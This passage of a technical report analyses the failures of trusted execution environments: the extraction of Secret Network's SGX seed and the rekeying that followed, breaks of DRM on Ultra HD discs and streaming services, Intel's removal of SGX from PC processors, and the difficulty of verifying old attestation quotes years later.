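SCRT Labs said it was confident that no data had leaked and that it knew of no malicious use of the flaw. It based this partly on the public record of registrations, which let it identify the type of machine each node used. Vulnerable machines made up less than 5% of the nodes that had joined. About 20 had joined since August, including all of the researchers' own, and the company could link nearly all the others to known operators it considered harmless. SGX.Fail gives the developers' estimate as 4% of the nodes registered before October 4.

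This is reasonable evidence that strangers did not rush to register vulnerable machines that August and September, but much weaker evidence that nobody took the seed. Extracting it from one machine would have exposed the whole network, so the company needed to rule out every machine, and it could not account for quite all of them. Knowing who owns a machine also doesn't show what the owner did with it.

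The estimate also leaves out anyone who avoided the public record. SGX.Fail explains that an attacker who already ran a sound node could have used it to pass the seed privately to a vulnerable machine. The second machine would still have needed a verdict from Intel before October 4, but it would never have appeared on the ledger. People who planned to misuse the seed and wanted to hide it were the most likely to do this, so the estimate is least reliable for them. SCRT Labs acknowledged that such offline attacks were possible in theory but called them implausible in this case, without giving its reasons.

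The later stages of an attack would have been just as hard to observe, since an attacker can decrypt a downloaded copy of the ledger without contacting the network. No available record could rule out a theft, although a thief could prove one by signing a message, as the researchers did. SGX.Fail therefore advised users to assume that the privacy of their past transactions was no longer guaranteed.

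### Admission after the freeze

An upgrade on November 2, 2022, partly reopened registration, for processor types on an approved list. It also ejected vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets, and their owners could rejoin only after patching. SCRT Labs later restricted new nodes to server-class hardware.

The deletion could not remove any copies owners had made. The sealed seed is a file on the operator's disk. For an upgrade the following year, Secret Network instructed operators to back up the folder that contains it. An owner who had kept a backup and an unpatched machine could presumably still extract the seed after being ejected.

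SCRT Labs knew of the problem for 57 days before users learned of it on November 29. The company says that everyone involved agreed to the delay so that nobody could exploit the flaw in the meantime. Registration had already closed, so the delay could help mainly against people who held a vulnerable machine and had not realised its value. During the delay, users kept sending private transactions under a seed that outsiders had already extracted. The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* reported the developers' position that they had resolved the issue. They had stopped admitting machines with the flaw, but they could not make past transactions private again.

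The network reacted sooner to another SGX flaw the following summer. An upgrade proposal recorded by Valopers (2023), a site that tracks the network's votes, admitted only patched machines and gave existing operators one week, until August 21, 2023, to patch their machines or move to patched ones. That deadline was 29 days before Intel's own enforcement was due, on September 19. BIOS fixes for earlier flaws had often taken longer than a week, so some operators may have had to change machines.

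### Changing the seed

Secret Network first changed its seed on or about March 1, 2023, almost five months after the freeze, as part of software version 1.7, which was due at block 7,719,500. According to the network's release notes, a critical bug in the new version prevented new nodes from joining and existing ones from restarting. Valopers' *Secret Network v1.8 Emergency Upgrade (revised time)* (2023) records that token holders approved a fix within a day, with 99.96% in favour, and scheduled it for block 7,760,000, expected on March 4.

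Secret Network's *Consensus seed rotation* explains that the network encrypted new data under a new seed but left older data under the original one. Nodes therefore needed both seeds, and each new node received both when it registered. The change protected new data from a thief who had only the original seed, but an attacker who broke into a node after March 2023 could obtain both seeds and read the entire history.

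Existing nodes collected the new seed from a server run by SCRT Labs. The server sent each node a random challenge and required a fresh attestation that included it. This check protected the seed only if attestation rejected vulnerable machines. If the network had changed its seed in September 2022, a machine vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak could have passed the check and received the new seed. By March 2023 the network had ejected such machines, and Intel had begun to enforce its patches.

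The network changed its seed for the second time in September 2025. Valopers' *Secret Network v1.21 Upgrade* (2025) records the successful vote and an expected date of September 11. *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.21*, the developers' announcement, calls the method "lazy" seed rotation because the new seed applied only to new contract data. The upgrade left re-encrypting the older data to a later release. The original seed and its successor each protected about 30 months of private transactions before the network replaced them. Secret Network later credited a change of seed to version 1.22, which may have been this change or a third.

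### Who could open the seed

For most of this time, users also had to trust SCRT Labs not to read the seed. Nodes sealed it to the developer's identity, so any program that SCRT Labs signed could open it on a machine that held a copy. *Secret Network v 1.18*, an upgrade proposal that preceded the second change of seed, replaced this with sealing to the measurement.

Under the stricter policy, a serious bug in a new enclave could have locked everyone out of the network's data. The proposal therefore allowed the old enclave to export its keys to a corrected one if enough validators (the operators who run consensus) signed the request. This required signatures from validators with 66% of the voting power, or from any 11 on a fixed list of 25. The developers chose a varied list to make collusion unlikely, but any 11 validators on it could in principle approve a program that revealed the seed.

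The network also became more selective about which machines it admitted. In October 2025, Secret Network said it had suspended new registrations and drawn up a list of trusted nodes in response to new attacks by researchers who had physical access to the servers. A later plan, *Upcoming Network Upgrades*, proposed letting token holders vote on whether to admit more machines and accepting machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud without a vote. It also proposed banning older processors that were no longer supported.

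| Period | Who could join | Who could change the code that opens the seed | What one broken node could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to October 2022 | Anyone whose machine passed attestation | SCRT Labs, through its signature | All private data since launch |
| March 2023 to September 2025 | Owners of patched servers that passed attestation | SCRT Labs; from version 1.18, token holders or an emergency group of validators | All private data, since nodes held both seeds |
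| After September 2025 | Operators on the trusted list, with plans for votes and Azure machines | Token holders or an emergency group of validators | All data under any seed the node still needed |

After the upgrades, fewer people could break a node or change its code, but a single broken node could still reveal nearly everything, so the last column of the table hardly changes.

### Designs that would reveal less

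Other private blockchains can be designed differently. In 2022, SGX.Fail listed Oasis and Phala as related projects that had not yet publicly launched their smart contracts. The extraction of Secret Network's seed is therefore not evidence that one broken node would expose all of their data. That depends on who holds a network's master keys, how often those keys change and which keys an ordinary node receives.

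A network could give each group of contracts its own key and send a node only the keys for the contracts it runs. With ten groups of equal size, a compromised node that served one group would reveal about a tenth of the data. But fewer nodes could then check each contract's results. The keys must also be independent, because if they all came from one master secret, a node holding that secret could derive every key.

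Alternatively, a few dedicated machines could hold the master secret and issue limited keys to the other nodes. An attacker who broke into an ordinary node would then learn little, but could still learn everything by breaking into a dedicated machine. This makes sense if the dedicated machines' operators are easier to vet than the public, but it gives up some of the openness a permissionless network is meant to provide.

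Frequent key changes help only if nodes delete the old keys. Suppose a network changes its key every day, re-encrypts its current data and deletes the previous key. A thief who breaks a node today can read today's balances but not last month's messages. New nodes would have to start from a recent copy of the data, because they could no longer decrypt and replay the ledger from the beginning. Secret Network's seed changes did not protect older data in this way, because its nodes still needed the old seeds to read it.

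### The network without its developer

SCRT Labs stopped supporting the blockchain on September 1, 2026. In its *Signaling Proposal*, the company had asked token holders to move the SCRT coin to another network, Arbitrum, and said it would leave regardless of their decision. Blockworks' *Secret Token Transparency Filing* reports that token holders rejected the move in July and voted on August 19 to continue the existing chain. The Secret Network Foundation now pays for the chain's development.

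The departure matters for security because SCRT Labs had done most of the emergency work. It revoked the registration credential in 2022, worked with Intel on the allow-list and ran the server that distributed the new seed. In *Secret^3*, the foundation's director, Loud (2026), warned that the chain had been poorly maintained for some time and that her team would inherit the technical debt. That team will have to respond to the next SGX flaw. It can change the seed again and admit machines more carefully, but transactions sent before March 2023 remain readable to anyone who holds the original seed.

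## Copy protection for films and streaming

Digital rights management (DRM) sends an encrypted film to a device that the customer owns. The device has to show the film without letting the customer keep a decrypted copy. The likely attacker is therefore the paying customer, whereas an operator who extracted Secret Network's seed would have been spying on strangers.

Copy protection is about the hardest test a TEE can face. The customer has the device at home, can refuse its updates and can keep trying to break it for years without anyone noticing. The protection has to hold against every customer, because one person who decrypts a film can put it online for everyone else, and the people who download it need no technical skill. An attacker needs only one streaming subscription, and *Microsoft Warbird and PMP* (2024), by the Polish security company Security Explorations, compares its price of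 €10 to €15 with the nearly a billion dollars that one film can earn.

### The keys to an Ultra HD disc

AACS 2, the second generation of the Advanced Access Content System, protects the 4K films on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. AACS LA, the industry consortium that maintains the system, published the specification of the first generation but kept the second secret, and it requires licensees to obfuscate or encrypt the code. Van Schaik and colleagues reverse-engineered the protocol and found that a player has to meet three conditions before it can decrypt a disc.

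- It needs a certificate from AACS LA, which it presents to the disc drive.
- It must not be on the list of revoked players. An unrevoked player has device keys that unlock a "media key" stored on the disc in encrypted form.
- The disc must be an original pressing, with an identifier that a licensed drive reads out only to a licensed player.

The player then computes K = G(M, V), where M is the media key, V is the disc's identifier and G is a one-way function. It uses K to decrypt the key that decrypts the film. A revoked player cannot obtain M and a copied disc has no valid V, so in either case the player cannot compute K.

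The copy protection works only if the player's owner cannot read the device keys. On a PC the owner can read ordinary memory, so software players had to keep the keys in an SGX enclave.

### PowerDVD and the out-of-date machines

CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play these discs on a PC. Software players for the first generation of AACS had shipped with their keys inside the program, where owners could search for them. PowerDVD shipped without keys and received them from CyberLink's server after an enclave attested itself to the server. A second enclave then used the keys to decrypt discs. According to *Full AACSess*, the abstract of a 2023 CCC talk, AACS 2 had resisted outside analysis for many years.

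The weak point was the server's policy of accepting machines that attestation had marked as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an old Intel processor that lacked the fix for Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that exposes such keys. They used the key to sign a quote containing the measurement of CyberLink's genuine enclave, although the program that contacted the server ran outside SGX. The server could not distinguish this program from the genuine enclave and sent it working disc keys.

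The researchers then used an adapted open-source video player to play an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX. They concluded that the keys would also let someone copy discs. The server's reply had also included the key to the second enclave's encrypted code, so they could read the secret AACS 2 algorithm and publish the first description of it. They found nearly the same code, unprotected, elsewhere in PowerDVD. It appeared to be a debugging module that CyberLink had shipped by mistake, in breach of AACS LA's rules. They thought AACS 2 itself was technically well designed and blamed its defeat on its reliance on SGX.

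On Secret Network, Intel's service had given a vulnerable machine its highest status, so the network had no warning. PowerDVD's server received a correct attestation report showing that the machine lacked patches, but CyberLink had chosen to release the keys anyway.

Van Schaik and colleagues explain this choice by the product's audience. They say PowerDVD may have had more users who needed SGX than any other product, and CyberLink could hardly expect them to update their BIOS before watching a film. Genkin and Garman add, in slides for a talk, *SGX.Fail*, that many of these users were probably not technical. This explanation is the researchers' inference, not a statement by CyberLink, but it fits the company's advice to customers. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reports that after Intel dropped SGX from newer PC processors, CyberLink suggested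 keeping an older processor, staying off Windows 11 and not updating Intel's drivers. Having given that advice, CyberLink would find it hard to justify rejecting machines for being out of date.

The researchers reported their findings to CyberLink and helped it respond. But when they published in November 2022, more than four years after Foreshadow became public, they expected PowerDVD to keep accepting unpatched machines, which would leave it open to nearly every published SGX attack.

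### What revocation could repair

AACS does not depend on SGX to deal with stolen keys. Each disc carries several copies of the media key, which the disc's maker encrypts so that revoked players can't decrypt any of them. A separate copy for every player would take too much space, so AACS treats the players as the leaves of a binary tree and gives each one keys that it shares with large groups of others. If there are eight players and AACS LA has revoked the fifth, the maker needs only one encrypted copy, under a key that every player except the fifth can derive.

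In a tree of 2ʰ players, this method requires each player to store *h*(*h* + 1)/2 keys. PowerDVD gave each user 253 keys, which fits a tree with *h* = 22, or about 4.2 million players. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that the full AACS 2 tree was larger and that AACS LA had divided it into regions of this size so that a revocation in one region did not affect the others.

A revoked key still works on every disc made before the revocation, however, because discs cannot be changed after manufacture. By comparing discs, the researchers found that AACS LA had revoked 45 keys in nine small batches and later another 1,000 at once. Three of the nine batches fell within PowerDVD's range. The discs do not show why AACS LA revoked them, but an earlier theft is one possible explanation.

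The researchers recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with different keys and use the "traitor tracing" in the newest version, AACS 2.1, which makes different groups of players derive the media key in different ways so that a leaked key can be traced to a group. It allows 65,536 variants, compared with 1,024 in the first generation. If a pirated 4K copy appeared, AACS LA could then revoke the compromised key before the next releases. Copying discs for private use would not trigger this response.

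### Where streaming services decrypt

A streaming service has more control than a disc maker because its server takes part whenever a customer starts a film, and can refuse a device it previously accepted. The server sends the encrypted film and separately issues a licence containing the content keys. Only the DRM module on the customer's device should be able to open that licence.

Google's Widevine is the most widespread of these systems. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) cites an estimate of more than five billion devices. It describes a chain of keys on Android phones, in which a device key protects the delivery of a second, longer-lasting private key. That second key unlocks a new session key for each licence, and the session key protects the content keys. The device key has much the same role as an SGX attestation key, because the servers treat whoever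 holds it as a genuine device.

Widevine and its main competitor, Microsoft's PlayReady, both have security levels, and services can decide what to send to each.

| Level | Where decryption takes place | Content it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Widevine L3 | Ordinary software | Video below HD resolution |
| Widevine L1 | A TEE, such as a phone's TrustZone | HD and Ultra HD |
| PlayReady SL2000 | Mostly ordinary software | Less valuable content |
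| PlayReady SL3000 | Protected hardware | Full 1080p, 4K and early releases |

Widevine also defines a level called L2, but Android does not use it. The last row is based on Microsoft's description of the purpose of hardware DRM on Windows 10.

### Breaks of software protection

Software protection has failed repeatedly. Patat and colleagues studied four Android phones, three running L1 and one running L3. The L3 code was heavily obfuscated, but the L1 program in the phones' TEE was not, and it contained readable debugging messages. The researchers learned the protocol from the L1 program, then used this knowledge to recover L3's device key without undoing all the obfuscation. The attack did not expose L1's keys. The researchers reported the flaw to Google and handed over the extracted keys for revocation.

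Others had broken L3 too. A 2025 talk at the security conference Hack.lu described several earlier breaks by different people, including a tutorial for pirates. *Narrowbeer* (Roudot and Sabt, 2025) showed that one licence could be reused on different desktop computers, and confirmed this with real streaming services.

There is clear evidence that people have exploited weaknesses in copy protection for streaming video. In 2020 Google acted against a browser extension that extracted Widevine's content keys. At the end of 2021, code that could download HD video from Disney+, Amazon and Netflix appeared on GitHub, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Takes Down Widevine Dump Forks Following MPA Complaint* (2022). The film industry had it removed within weeks, but most such tools had already been circulating in private groups. In April 2025 the owner of OnlyFans asked GitHub to remove another set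 of tools. TorrentFreak's *DRM-Free OnlyFans Downloads See Widevine Project Nuked From GitHub* says that Widevine-protected material ends up on pirate sites "almost without exception", though some of those copies may have come from other sources, such as discs.

The 2021 tools could download HD video, although L3 devices are supposed to receive only lower resolutions. The tools may have used keys from better-protected devices, or the services may have sent HD video to software clients. Services did send HD video to software clients that used PlayReady on Windows. Security Explorations extracted content keys from PlayReady's software version on Windows 10 and 11, and used them to decrypt 1080p films from the Polish service Canal+ Online. It also extracted keys issued by Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video and Sky Showtime. It checked these keys using the signature that PlayReady puts on every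 licence. The key to that signature is delivered with the content key, so a correct signature confirmed the extraction.

Some of the Windows computers supported hardware DRM, but their owners could turn it off. When it was off, all the services tested fell back on software protection, from which the company could extract the keys. As with PowerDVD, the server did not require the stronger protection that was available.

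The company also extracted the private keys that identify a PlayReady client. An attacker with these keys can request licences from outside Windows' protected environment, much as the PowerDVD researchers obtained disc keys from outside SGX. Security Explorations says neither Microsoft nor the streaming services can detect a stolen identity. SecurityWeek reported that it asked the services about the findings and that none clearly confirmed or denied them. Amazon said it had passed the findings to Microsoft and had no evidence of misuse against Prime Video.

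Security Explorations wanted to sell its research and for months refused to give Microsoft the details through the usual reporting channel. It handed over the full package for free in November 2024, two weeks before publishing a technical report. In April 2026, Security Explorations' tests still found one of the weaknesses in Windows 10 with extended security updates. Its tests of Windows 11 ended in March 2025, so they don't show whether Microsoft has fixed that version since.

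### Ways around hardware protection

Hardware-backed DRM has a better record. The clearest public failures happened around the protected hardware rather than inside it.

In 2025 somebody posted certificates for PlayReady's SL3000 level on GitHub. These certificates identify a device as eligible for the most valuable content, so a leak can defeat the system even if the chips have no flaw. Microsoft asked GitHub to remove the files, which TorrentFreak took as confirmation that they were genuine. Red Hot Cyber adds that the source of the leak is unknown, but its account otherwise follows TorrentFreak's so closely that it is hardly independent confirmation. Both say pirates might be able to decrypt 4K video, but neither reports having seen it happen.

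Device makers have considerable freedom in how they protect such certificates. According to Microsoft's *Developing SL3000 Products*, a finished device must meet Microsoft's rules and use a compliant component, but it does not need a review by an outside laboratory. The component's maker may review the component's security itself. The abstract of a talk at Recon (2025), a reverse-engineering conference, says that hardware DRM keys may be easier to obtain than one might expect. It lists weaknesses in a smart TV's TrustZone system and in the protected video path of Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller in Intel PCs. According to the abstract, operational mistakes also exposed details of both PlayReady and Widevine.

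Ruytenberg, Karvandi and colleagues (2026), in *Now Playing in Plaintext*, captured decrypted audio without attacking the keys. A computer has to send decrypted sound to its audio hardware, which on ordinary PCs lies outside the TEE. The researchers placed a hypervisor beneath the operating system and copied the sound on its way to that hardware. They recorded Netflix audio under both PlayReady SL3000 and Widevine L1, without special equipment. Video is harder to capture this way because the protected path extends through the graphics processor to an encrypted connection with the screen.

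The researchers knew of no flaws in the decryption at either of these levels, so their result concerns where the protection ends. Any film or song has to leave the TEE for someone to see or hear it. They suggested extending the protection to the audio device, but this would make all current audio devices obsolete. They reported the problem in September 2025 and were still waiting for the vendors' response in June 2026.

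It is unclear how much hardware protection desktop computers have. Ruytenberg and colleagues list Netflix in Chrome as using Widevine L1 with Intel SGX, while Roudot and Sabt (2026) describe Widevine on desktops as entirely software-based. They may be describing different configurations. Either way, a service that wants to know what protects its film has to find out which level a particular computer is using.

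### How the industry lives with failure

Streaming services have kept using DRM through all of this. They need it only to keep copying inconvenient enough, for long enough, that most viewers pay.

Sending only lower-resolution video to less secure devices limits what pirates can copy when a device is broken. If someone extracts the keys from an L3 phone, pirates get a poorer version of the film than the one on sale, provided that the service enforces the resolution limit.

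Device revocation is meant to stop a stolen identity from working. Microsoft's *PlayReady Certificates and Certificate Authority* describes certificates as documents that grant and revoke a device's privileges. A content owner can also refuse clients that have not been updated recently, according to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Both measures burden honest customers, and companies hesitate to use them.

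In 2022 Security Explorations showed that it could imitate a set-top box from the broadcaster Canal+ and download films from its library. According to Security Explorations' *Microsoft PlayReady*, Microsoft agreed that the box's certificate should count as compromised but decided not to revoke it immediately. Microsoft saw no sign of large-scale piracy and no strong pressure from content owners. It also blamed the box and Canal+, which was responsible for checking who could request licences. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP security research* (2024) quotes Microsoft's request to make clear that PlayReady itself was not at fault.

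Microsoft revoked the certificate on August 12, 2024, two years after the report. Within an hour of work, Security Explorations had its tool downloading films again. It replaced the revoked identity with one from a Windows PC, which the Canal+ server accepted because both certificates led back to the same Microsoft root key. Security Explorations says there are hundreds of millions of such Windows identities, with no expiry date. Revoking them one at a time would achieve little while the server accepted the rest. Canal+ had meanwhile protected its films by shutting down its video-on-demand service on several older set-top boxes, which left the owners of those boxes without it. News reports linked the shutdown to the company's work on content security.

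Watermarks are hidden marks that link a copy to the account or device that received it, so the service can trace a leak and cut off its source. Security Explorations points out that this works only after a copy has surfaced. Several subscribers could also combine their copies to obscure the mark, and people who share keys for online viewing may not leave a marked copy.

The industry benefits most from how quickly its content loses value. A new film is worth far more in its first weeks than a few years later, and a live football match loses most of its value when it ends. If a film's remaining value halves every three months and its protection lasts a year, a break at that point exposes only (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, of the original value.

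Services can reinforce this by changing their keys often. Satellite television changed its decryption keys about every ten seconds, although pirates still shared them. Security Explorations examined streaming licences, and those whose duration it could determine lasted between six hours and a month. But the keys inside stayed the same for longer. Canal+ licences for live channels were valid for only eight hours, yet the channels used the same keys on April 24 and May 11, 2024. The short licences therefore gave little protection against someone who had already extracted a key.

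### Secrets and claims that have to last

Little of this tolerance applies to a secret that keeps its value. If the halving time in the example above were fifty years instead of three months, a break after one year would expose almost 99% of the original value. Medical records and the old transactions on Secret Network are closer to this case than to that of a film. Delaying a break still helps, since some patients or traders will have less to hide by then, but the owner of the secret cannot count on it becoming worthless.

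The owner also has no future releases for a new key to protect, and as on Secret Network, a new key can't protect data that a thief has already copied. The film industry's practice of limiting what it sends to less secure devices does carry over to AI training, because a service can keep its most sensitive records off machines with known flaws. But PowerDVD and the streaming services on Windows show how easily commercial pressure can undermine such a rule.

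A forged quote offered as proof of how a computer carried out a calculation is likely to go unnoticed, whereas a studio can notice that a film has been pirated. Even in copy protection, a lack of visible piracy can mislead. Microsoft cited the lack of visible piracy as a reason not to revoke the Canal+ certificate. Security Explorations replied that someone could have been quietly collecting the films, since Canal+ had no watermarks to trace them.

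If a theft is discovered, revoking the key stops the forger from using it in future but does not show which earlier quotes were genuine. A relying party that knows when the theft happened can still trust the quotes it received before then. Someone who first sees a quote years later cannot rely on its date alone, because the thief could have signed it at any time since the theft and backdated it. A dated copy held by someone other than the machine's owner would show that the quote was not forged after that date, but it could still have been forged earlier.

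## Intel's removal of SGX from client processors

CyberLink could choose which PCs its server would trust, but only from those Intel had equipped with SGX. PowerDVD lost the SGX support it relied on without anyone having to break an enclave. Intel first dropped SGX from new PC processors and later closed the service that checked quotes from the older ones.

### What Intel withdrew and what it kept

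SGX first shipped in 2015, in Intel's Skylake processors. Intel's datasheet for its 11th-generation desktop processors (Rocket Lake) lists SGX under "Deprecated Technologies" without explanation (Intel, 2022). The cited revision dates from May 2022, but the deprecation was earlier. gHacks had found the same entry in the 11th- and 12th-generation datasheets by January 14, 2022, and the security blog Unmitigated Risk dates the deprecation to 2021.

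For SGX on client processors, "deprecated" meant removed, although the word often describes a feature that still works but has no future. In a support article reviewed in April 2022, Intel wrote of the "removal" of SGX and told customers that 11th-generation and newer Core processors could not play Ultra HD discs.

Intel's support for SGX on 10th-generation processors is less clear. Dell's *PowerDVD unable to play UHD-BD video* relays Intel's recommendation not to use SGX on Comet Lake, a 10th-generation design, because Intel no longer supported it. CyberLink, however, was telling its customers that 10th-generation processors were suitable. Intel's *Software Security Guidance* lists an SGX fix for some Comet Lake laptop processors as late as May 2025, so support had not ended completely.

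Intel kept SGX on its server processors. Anil Rao, an Intel vice president, wrote that SGX was available on third-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon E-2300 processors and would continue on later Xeons. The E-2300, like the 11th-generation desktop chips, is a Rocket Lake processor, and Intel's guidance gives both the same hardware identifier. Intel therefore sold SGX in the server version of a design while withdrawing it from the PC version. In a November 2022 product brief, Intel (2022) offered SGX on Xeon alongside TDX, and its guidance still treated both as current in August 2026.

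Intel is also reducing SGX support for Windows on servers. It says in release notes for its attestation software that it expects to stop updating the Windows versions of its SGX development kit, platform software and DCAP package by the end of 2026. Updates to the Linux versions continue.

### Intel's reason and other people's

Intel's explanation, given by Rao in *Rising to the Challenge*, was that for PCs the company had moved away from SGX towards "purpose-built security technologies aligned with key PC ecosystem partners and client use cases". Rao did not mention attacks, cost or weak demand. An Intel support page was already referring customers to the post by January 25, 2022.

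Commentators gave other reasons. The FPS Review and What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* attributed the removal to security vulnerabilities. HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) reported that Intel's official explanation was "market reasons", a phrase that does not appear in Rao's post. Unmitigated Risk argues that copy protection on desktops was too small a business to sustain the technology.

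Attacks do not easily explain all of Intel's decision to remove SGX from client processors. Foreshadow and SGAxe came before the decision, but ÆPIC Leak and the extraction of Secret Network's seed came after it. Intel also kept SGX on servers, which often hold more valuable data than a home PC. Attacks may still have been a stronger reason to remove SGX from PCs than from servers, because a cloud provider can patch its whole fleet while many home users never update their BIOS.

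The case for weak demand is also indirect. Van Schaik and colleagues thought PowerDVD might be SGX's most popular use on PCs. If it was, that use served a small and probably shrinking group, since What Hi-Fi? pointed out that relatively few PCs have a disc drive. Intel's statements contain no figures for usage or cost, so this explanation remains a guess.

### PowerDVD loses its platform

CyberLink could not replace SGX with ordinary software. The company said on its forum that a software player needs hardware-enforced protection to get a licence for Ultra HD discs, and that SGX was the only such method available. The film industry's rule therefore made the product depend on a feature that neither CyberLink nor the film industry controlled.

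CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies on my new Intel* told customers that supporting newer processors and the latest versions of Windows was "no longer feasible". It recommended staying with 7th- to 10th-generation processors. CyberLink had earlier advised against updates, but it later only warned customers to check that an update keeps SGX before installing it.

Customers who followed CyberLink's earlier advice and held back updates to keep SGX could miss fixes for unrelated flaws on the same PCs they used for email and banking. The advice was also bad for the film industry, because it steered customers towards older processors. These have more known SGX flaws in the survey by van Schaik and colleagues, so attackers had the most published ways to take disc keys from them.

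Keeping older hardware preserved Ultra HD Blu-ray playback only for a while. A Blu-ray forum user, Ruined (2023), reproduced a notice in which CyberLink said it would end Ultra HD playback and the online authentication behind it after October 2023. CyberLink confirms in the heading of a support article that PowerDVD 20, 21, 22 and 365 no longer supported the feature as of November 2023. According to whatever_gong82, in *If you own PowerDVD 22 Ultra, Cyberlink has removed 4K UHD Blu-ray*, an update on January 25, 2024 removed the feature from PowerDVD 22.

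Ending the authentication mattered even to customers who refused that update. CyberLink said PowerDVD needed an internet connection the first time it played an Ultra HD disc, and the program received its disc keys from the company's server. Someone who reinstalled the old program on a suitable PC would presumably no longer get the keys. The discs still played in standalone players.

### The end of the EPID service

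Intel's second withdrawal affected programs on processors that still had SGX. Intel's *End of Life Announcement* warned that the EPID service, the only service that could check quotes under the older scheme, would close on April 2, 2025, for all versions of its interface. It also said that Intel had already limited access to the test version from September 29, 2024.

Everyone who still sent quotes to the service had to move. Intel offered two replacements, DCAP and a hosted service called Trust Authority. According to Intel, its newer third-generation Xeon Scalable server processors already supported only DCAP.

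The move to DCAP was harder for software on PCs. All consumer processors with SGX supported EPID, but some of the oldest lack the hardware support that DCAP needs, so no software update could move those machines to it. PowerDVD's server had relied on EPID, so even if CyberLink had kept Ultra HD playback going in 2023, it would have had to rebuild the key delivery by April 2025 and might have lost some of the remaining customers.

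Intel did not name any products that missed the deadline, but the scheme's design implies what would have happened to them. After April 2, an enclave could still run and open data it had sealed earlier. But its developer's server could no longer verify new enclaves, so it had to reject them all or accept them unchecked. A product that attests only once, at installation, might seem to work normally for years, until its users replaced their computers.

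Intel has since removed the other half of the scheme. According to the release notes for a later version of the SGX development kit, Intel deleted the EPID library and stopped distributing the enclaves that obtained EPID keys and signed quotes with them.

DCAP deployments need maintenance too. In *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, Scott_R_Intel announced that Intel would retire two older interfaces to the service from which relying parties download certificates and reference data. Intel had planned to retire them by October 31, 2025, then extended the deadline to April 30, 2026. A company that moved to DCAP early and left its software alone would have had to change it again.

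### From enclaves to confidential virtual machines

While Intel was removing SGX from PCs, it was adding TDX to its servers. Unmitigated Risk describes this as a correction. In its account, Intel designed SGX for desktops whose owners might copy films, and cloud companies then adopted it for machines shared by many customers. According to HardenedVault, however, SGX's main purpose was always to establish trust between cloud providers and their tenants. Costan and Devadas's example of an enclave for medical images is also consistent with cloud use.

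Early SGX enclaves had too little memory for many server programs. Unmitigated Risk puts the initial limit at 128 MB. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB, more than a thousand times as much. Enclaves could move data in and out of protected memory, but this was slow. TDX can protect a whole virtual machine in the server's ordinary memory, and Xeon servers also allow much larger SGX enclaves than PCs did.

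The larger enclave memory on servers has weaker protection. On PCs, SGX kept a tree of counters and checksums over the enclave's memory, so the processor could detect if someone had altered the data or restored an old copy. The tree takes up space, slows each access, and grows with the memory it covers. For server SGX and TDX, Intel dropped the tree and used a simpler form of encryption, which attackers with physical access to the memory have since exploited.

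When a service moves from SGX to TDX, relying parties must also approve a new measurement, because the hash of a virtual machine covers different contents from the hash of an enclave, even if both run the same program. They depend on Intel as much as before, since Intel uses one certificate service for both technologies. An SGX enclave signs TDX quotes, so Intel cannot drop SGX from its servers without first giving TDX another way to sign them.

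### What the vendor has to keep supplying

Besides the processor, a relying party needs certificates, revocation lists, reference data and patches from Intel. Intel can stop supplying each of these at a different time.

The certificate for the key that Intel uses to sign reference data for SGX and TDX, valid from May 21, 2018 to May 21, 2025, came close to expiring before Intel replaced it. Jun Kimura of Datachain noticed that no replacement had appeared and asked whether there would be one in a thread on Intel's forum, *Intel SGX TCB Signing Certificate Expiry on May 21, 2025*. An Intel moderator replied that the company had issued a new certificate that day, and Kimura confirmed that his service still worked. He then asked whether Intel had a documented policy for such renewals, but the thread ends without an answer. If Intel had been late, verifiers that strictly enforce expiry dates,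 as Datachain's does, would have rejected sound machines.

The reference data expire much sooner, commonly after 30 days according to Intel, so a relying party that checks quotes every day needs new data about twelve times a year. The relying party can choose to have the verification software accept expired data, but its checks will then miss newly discovered flaws.

Intel stops patching a processor when its servicing period ends, and may also stop assessing new flaws in it. After that, a lack of published flaws may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

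### A statement from 2021, checked in 2031

Suppose a laboratory analyses a drug trial inside an SGX enclave in June 2021. The enclave puts a hash of the result in its quote, and the laboratory files the quote with its report. In June 2031 a regulator wants to confirm that the program named in the report produced the result. The checks she can make depend mostly on what the laboratory saved in 2021.

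| What the regulator needs | If the laboratory kept only the quote | If it also kept the checking data from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A check of an EPID quote | Not available since Intel closed the service in April 2025 | Intel's signed verdict from 2021, whose signature she can still verify |
| Certificates and revocation lists for a DCAP quote | Whatever Intel still publishes for that processor | The 2021 versions, expired but readable |
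| Reference data for a DCAP quote | Data from 2031, if Intel still lists the processor | The 2021 data, which show how Intel rated the machine at the time |
| The meaning of the measurement | The program's source code and the tools that built it | The same; Intel never had these |

The regulator can do nothing with an EPID quote that has no saved verdict, even if the quote is genuine. SGX reached the market in 2015 and the service closed in 2025, so Intel could check an EPID quote for at most about ten years after it was made.

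She can do more with a DCAP quote, but she may get two different answers. The machine counts as up to date under the 2021 data but probably as out of date under the 2031 data, because it lacks a decade of patches released after it signed. Both answers can be correct. The 2021 data show whether the laboratory met the standard of the day, while the 2031 data show whether the machine had flaws, still unpublished in 2021, that might have let its owner extract the attestation key.

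The regulator needs the older data to judge whether the laboratory acted carefully. If she suspects that it forged the result, she needs the newer data and evidence that the quote existed in 2021. Without that evidence, she cannot rule out that the laboratory forged the quote later and backdated it. The laboratory could even have attached genuine reference data from 2021, since Intel gave the same data to anyone who asked. It could easily have prevented this suspicion in 2021 by depositing the quote, the checking data and the program's source code with an outside archive that recorded the date.

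## Signal: contact discovery and PIN recovery

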